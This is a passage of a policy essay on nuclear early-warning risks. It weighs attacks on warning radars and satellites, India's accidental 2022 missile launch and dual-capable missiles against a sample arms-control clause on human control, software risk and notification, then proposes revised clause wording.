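Recent wars support Acton's prediction that states will attack warning systems, but they don't show what would follow such an attack between nuclear powers. On 28 February 2026 Iran struck an American early-warning radar in Qatar that cost about $1.1 billion. Iran claimed to have used a missile, but a drone was more likely, according to Ynetnews. Later photographs did not show whether the radar still worked (The Aviationist, 2026). By May, Iranian strikes had hit at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at American bases in the region, including radars and communications, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Washington had no reason to fear that nuclear missiles would follow, because Iran had none. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons either, damaged a Russian warning radar near Armavir in May 2024 without provoking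 a nuclear response.

Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, concluded that China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan non-nuclear attacks on shared targets in a conventional war. Their own systems differ:

- **United States.** The 2011 instruction gave the radars in Greenland, California and Britain two equal tasks, warning of an attack on North America and tracking missiles for the defences. In 2018 Washington threatened a possible nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls the threat disproportionate and thinks rivals might dismiss it as bluster.
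- **Russia.** Russian warning radars also track objects in space, so the United States might attack them to protect its own satellites. Russian specialists in Russia Matters' *Entanglement* think the loss of Russia's warning satellites might lead Moscow to begin preparing its long-range missiles for launch. The launch itself would probably wait until radars confirmed an attack or someone destroyed the radars.
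- **China.** Beijing reveals less about its systems, and it may not want to separate nuclear from conventional forces because doing so might weaken its ability to deter American attacks on the conventional ones. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, argues that China's sensors and command chain reveal more about its changing doctrine than its growing number of warheads. If China comes to depend on fast warning, blinding its satellites will be more dangerous than it was when China planned to absorb an attack first.

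More satellites could make each loss less alarming. In an older War on the Rocks article, the United States was expected to rely on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack. Hays and Mineiro (2024), in *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications*, quote the head of the Space Force asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command and control were spread across 400. But a network that large would probably also support conventional operations, which would give an enemy more reasons to attack it.

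Large numbers of satellites would also be a poor defence against a nuclear explosion in orbit. German media reported in November 2026 that Western intelligence services think Russia may deploy a nuclear-armed satellite this year, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026). *Russia Could Put a Nuclear Bomb Over Your Head Within Weeks* (Coleman, 2026), a personal newsletter, reports that the Kremlin dismissed the claim and that the analyst Pavel Podvig called the evidence extremely thin.

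The sample clause does little in this case. Its human control paragraph covers a response to "a warning of attack", and it is unclear whether a silent satellite counts as one. NORAD officers once treated an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis as a sign of attack. If the victim did the same, it would need data from two types of sensor just after losing one. A harder question, raised by the reported Russian procedure, is whether a radar's destruction can replace the confirmation it would have provided. If it can, an attacker with purely conventional aims could supply that confirmation by accident. Otherwise, an enemy could prevent a lawful launch on warning by destroying the radars first.

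The risk paragraph restricts the victim's software but not the attacker, who has raised the risk of a mistaken launch without using any AI in early warning. The consultation paragraph may not apply either, because in a war the victim probably knows who attacked the satellite. The attacker could say it had broken no rule, while the victim could say that anyone who blinds a nuclear warning system is preparing for nuclear war.

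Acton suggests a norm against cyber interference with command systems and a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude, which would protect the most important warning satellites. He admits that both would be very hard to define and implement. A ban on attacking warning satellites would also need a list of them, and a government could protect its conventional operations by listing every satellite it had. It would be easier to agree that the loss of a sensor never counts as detecting an attack. Each government could adopt that rule for its own officers, even during a war.

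### A missile fired by mistake

India's accidental missile launch of 9 March 2022 tests the clause on a real event. According to Kadidal and Gairola in *Technical fault causes Indian missile to crash in Pakistan*, the missile left Sirsa in northern India and flew about 200 kilometres before crashing near Mian Channu in Pakistan. Pakistan's military said its air defences detected the missile at 18:43 and that it crashed at 18:50. A ballistic missile would also take less than ten minutes to fly between Delhi and Islamabad.

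Pakistan's military spokesman described the incident to reporters the next day and named Sirsa as the launch site. On 11 March Pakistan's foreign office summoned India's chargé d'affaires. India's statement, which The Wire (2022) reports came out later that day, blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and announced an inquiry. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) recounts that an unnamed Pakistani official told Reuters on 12 March that the missile was a nuclear-capable BrahMos.

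Pakistan had about seven minutes to interpret the missile. Kimball points out that the missile was unarmed, hit no military target and killed nobody, and that relations between India and Pakistan were fairly calm at the time. In May 2025, when India was bombing targets deep inside Pakistan, the same accident would have looked much more like part of an attack.

Under the sample clause, Pakistan would have had to consult India, because Pakistan detected an unexplained event. India would have had no clear duty, because it had not "detected" the missile, knew roughly why it had flown, and could argue that one unarmed missile could not lead to nuclear war. India's statement, quoted in DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022), said "it is learnt that the missile landed in an area of Pakistan", as if India had needed to find out where it landed. The clause therefore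 puts the duty on the wrong government. The duty should fall on whoever loses control of a missile, start when they discover this, and cover cruise missiles as well as ballistic ones.

A notice sent five minutes after the accident would have arrived just before the crash. It might not have changed what Pakistan's air-defence crews did, but it would have reached leaders before they decided whether to retaliate. The first message would need to give only the number of missiles, whether they were armed and where they were heading.

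Read strictly, the human control paragraph would forbid both India and Pakistan from launching on warning. Neither is known to have infrared warning satellites, so neither could easily obtain the required data from two different types of sensor about a missile in flight. The ban would make an accident like this one less dangerous, and it would constrain India little because India's declared policy is to retaliate only after a nuclear attack. Pakistan might refuse, or claim that two radars of different designs were enough.

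The risk paragraph does not apply, because the accident involved neither AI nor a nuclear launch. Better software could still have helped Pakistan see that there was only one missile and that it was not heading for a nuclear base or the capital.

### A missile that could carry either warhead

Some missiles, such as China's DF-26 and Russia's Iskander, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. In *Is It a Nuke?*, Acton (2020) calls it a false positive when a state mistakes a conventional weapon for a nuclear one, and a false negative when it does the reverse.

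Both mistakes have been made about weapons that had not been launched. In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped about 80 cruise missiles and their nuclear warheads to Cuba. American intelligence identified the missiles but thought they were conventional, so invasion planners seriously underestimated the danger. In 1973 the United States wrongly believed that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt, which contributed to its nuclear alert that October.

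Acton thinks this confusion is probably more dangerous before a launch than after it. It can last for weeks, which gives a government time to put forces on alert or attack the missiles. Any nuclear-armed state can make the mistake before a launch, whereas in 2020 only Russia and the United States could order a nuclear response before incoming warheads exploded. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, he gives the example of American forces hunting down DF-26s that they believed were conventional. They might destroy nuclear weapons without meaning to, which Beijing would regard as extremely escalatory.

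Better classification software might recognise the type of missile sooner, count the missiles more accurately and predict where they will land. But if a missile's nuclear and conventional warheads have much the same weight and shape, it produces the same plume and radar echo with either one, and more training data would not help the software tell them apart. If one DF-26 in five carried a nuclear warhead, a perfect classifier would identify the missile as a DF-26 and still leave a 20 per cent chance that it was nuclear. In a volley of ten, each loaded independently, the chance of at least one nuclear warhead would be about 89 per cent.

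A model could better distinguish nuclear from conventional missiles before launch, when it can look for special guards, warhead vehicles or the habits of particular units. Acton reports that China seems to keep the two types in separate launch brigades, which would help. But the areas where the brigades deploy may overlap, and China would try to hide its movements in a war. The model would also learn from examples that intelligence analysts had labelled, including any mistakes like the one in Cuba, and its score would not reveal them.

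When the evidence is unclear, leaders tend to assume that a weapon is nuclear. The sample clause does not discourage this because it refers to an "attack" without specifying a nuclear one. Two types of sensor could confirm an attack by a conventional missile, and the leader could then lawfully order a nuclear response. The target state would say it had followed every step, while the state that fired the missile would object that nobody had confirmed a nuclear attack.

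A possible remedy is a clause requiring a state to wait if the missiles it has detected could not destroy its ability to retaliate. The reasoning comes from optimists in the debate about what happens after launch, who argue that a small attack gives Russia, for instance, no rational reason to respond at once, because its nuclear forces would survive. The United States already has a satellite system for detecting nuclear explosions, with its own reporting channel, so it would soon know what kind of warhead had arrived. Pessimists reply that leaders might take a few missiles for the start of a much larger attack, and the clause would not resolve that worry. A single missile aimed at the capital could also kill the people who were supposed to wait.

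Governments could also reduce the confusion in advance. Acton proposes that China, Russia and the United States declare which of their missiles and aircraft are nuclear, conventional or dual-use, and agree not to acquire dual-use missiles of intercontinental range. A declaration helps only if the rival believes it. According to War on the Rocks, Norway and Denmark had conventional-only Honest John rockets during the Cold War, and their leaders worried that adversaries would assume the United States had secretly stored nuclear warheads nearby. Some governments may also want their rivals to be unsure. Acton thinks that China may use the uncertainty to deter attacks on its conventional missiles, and that Pakistan may want rivals to think at least one of its conventional missiles is dual-use.

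### Comparing the three forms

| Case | Human control | Limit on risk | Duty to notify or consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of sensor reports an attack in a crisis | Most useful, if both types must detect the attack | Helps only in advance, through tests under crisis conditions | Some use, but a denial proves little |
| Someone attacks a shared satellite | Can stop leaders from treating the loss as confirmation | Does not restrain the attacker | Useful if the channel still works in wartime |
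| A neighbour fires a missile by mistake | Leaves the target's officers only minutes | Does not apply to a conventional missile | Most useful, if the duty falls on the side that fired |
| Sensors cannot identify the warhead | Useful only if it makes leaders wait for an explosion | Tests cannot reveal the warhead | Most useful before launch, through declarations |

Human control helps most in the first case and notification in the third, so an agreement with only one of them would leave a serious gap. The risk pledge never determines what to do during an event, so it works better as a condition for installing software than as part of the threshold definition.

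With these changes, the clause might read:

> *Human control.* No party shall launch nuclear weapons because of a warning unless two types of sensor that work on different physical principles have each detected an attack, trained officers have examined the data from each, and a human leader has then decided how to respond to that attack. Losing a sensor does not count as detecting an attack.
>
> *Uncertain warheads.* A party shall not treat detected missiles as nuclear-armed until a nuclear weapon has exploded, unless the missiles could destroy its ability to retaliate.
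>
> *Software.* Before a party installs or changes early-warning software, it shall test the software with officers in simulated crises. It shall not use the software if the officers accept more false alarms than before.
>
> *Notification.* A party that loses control of any missile that may reach the other's territory shall notify the other's military command within five minutes of discovering the loss. A party that detects an unannounced launch, or loses a satellite or radar to a physical attack, shall ask the other party about it at once, whatever its own software reports.

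The duty to ask about a lost sensor excludes cyberattacks, for which the slower notice proposed earlier would be safer.

The revised clause is clearer, but governments would be less willing to sign it. Its first paragraph conflicts with Russia's reported practice of treating destroyed radars as grounds for a launch, and could tempt an enemy to destroy radars. A drafter could address this by letting a third type of sensor, such as one that detects nuclear explosions, replace a destroyed one. The paragraph on uncertain warheads lets each government judge whether its forces would survive. Britain and France could rarely claim that a few missiles threatened their submarines at sea, but a state with a small arsenal in known silos could claim that almost any attack threatened its forces.
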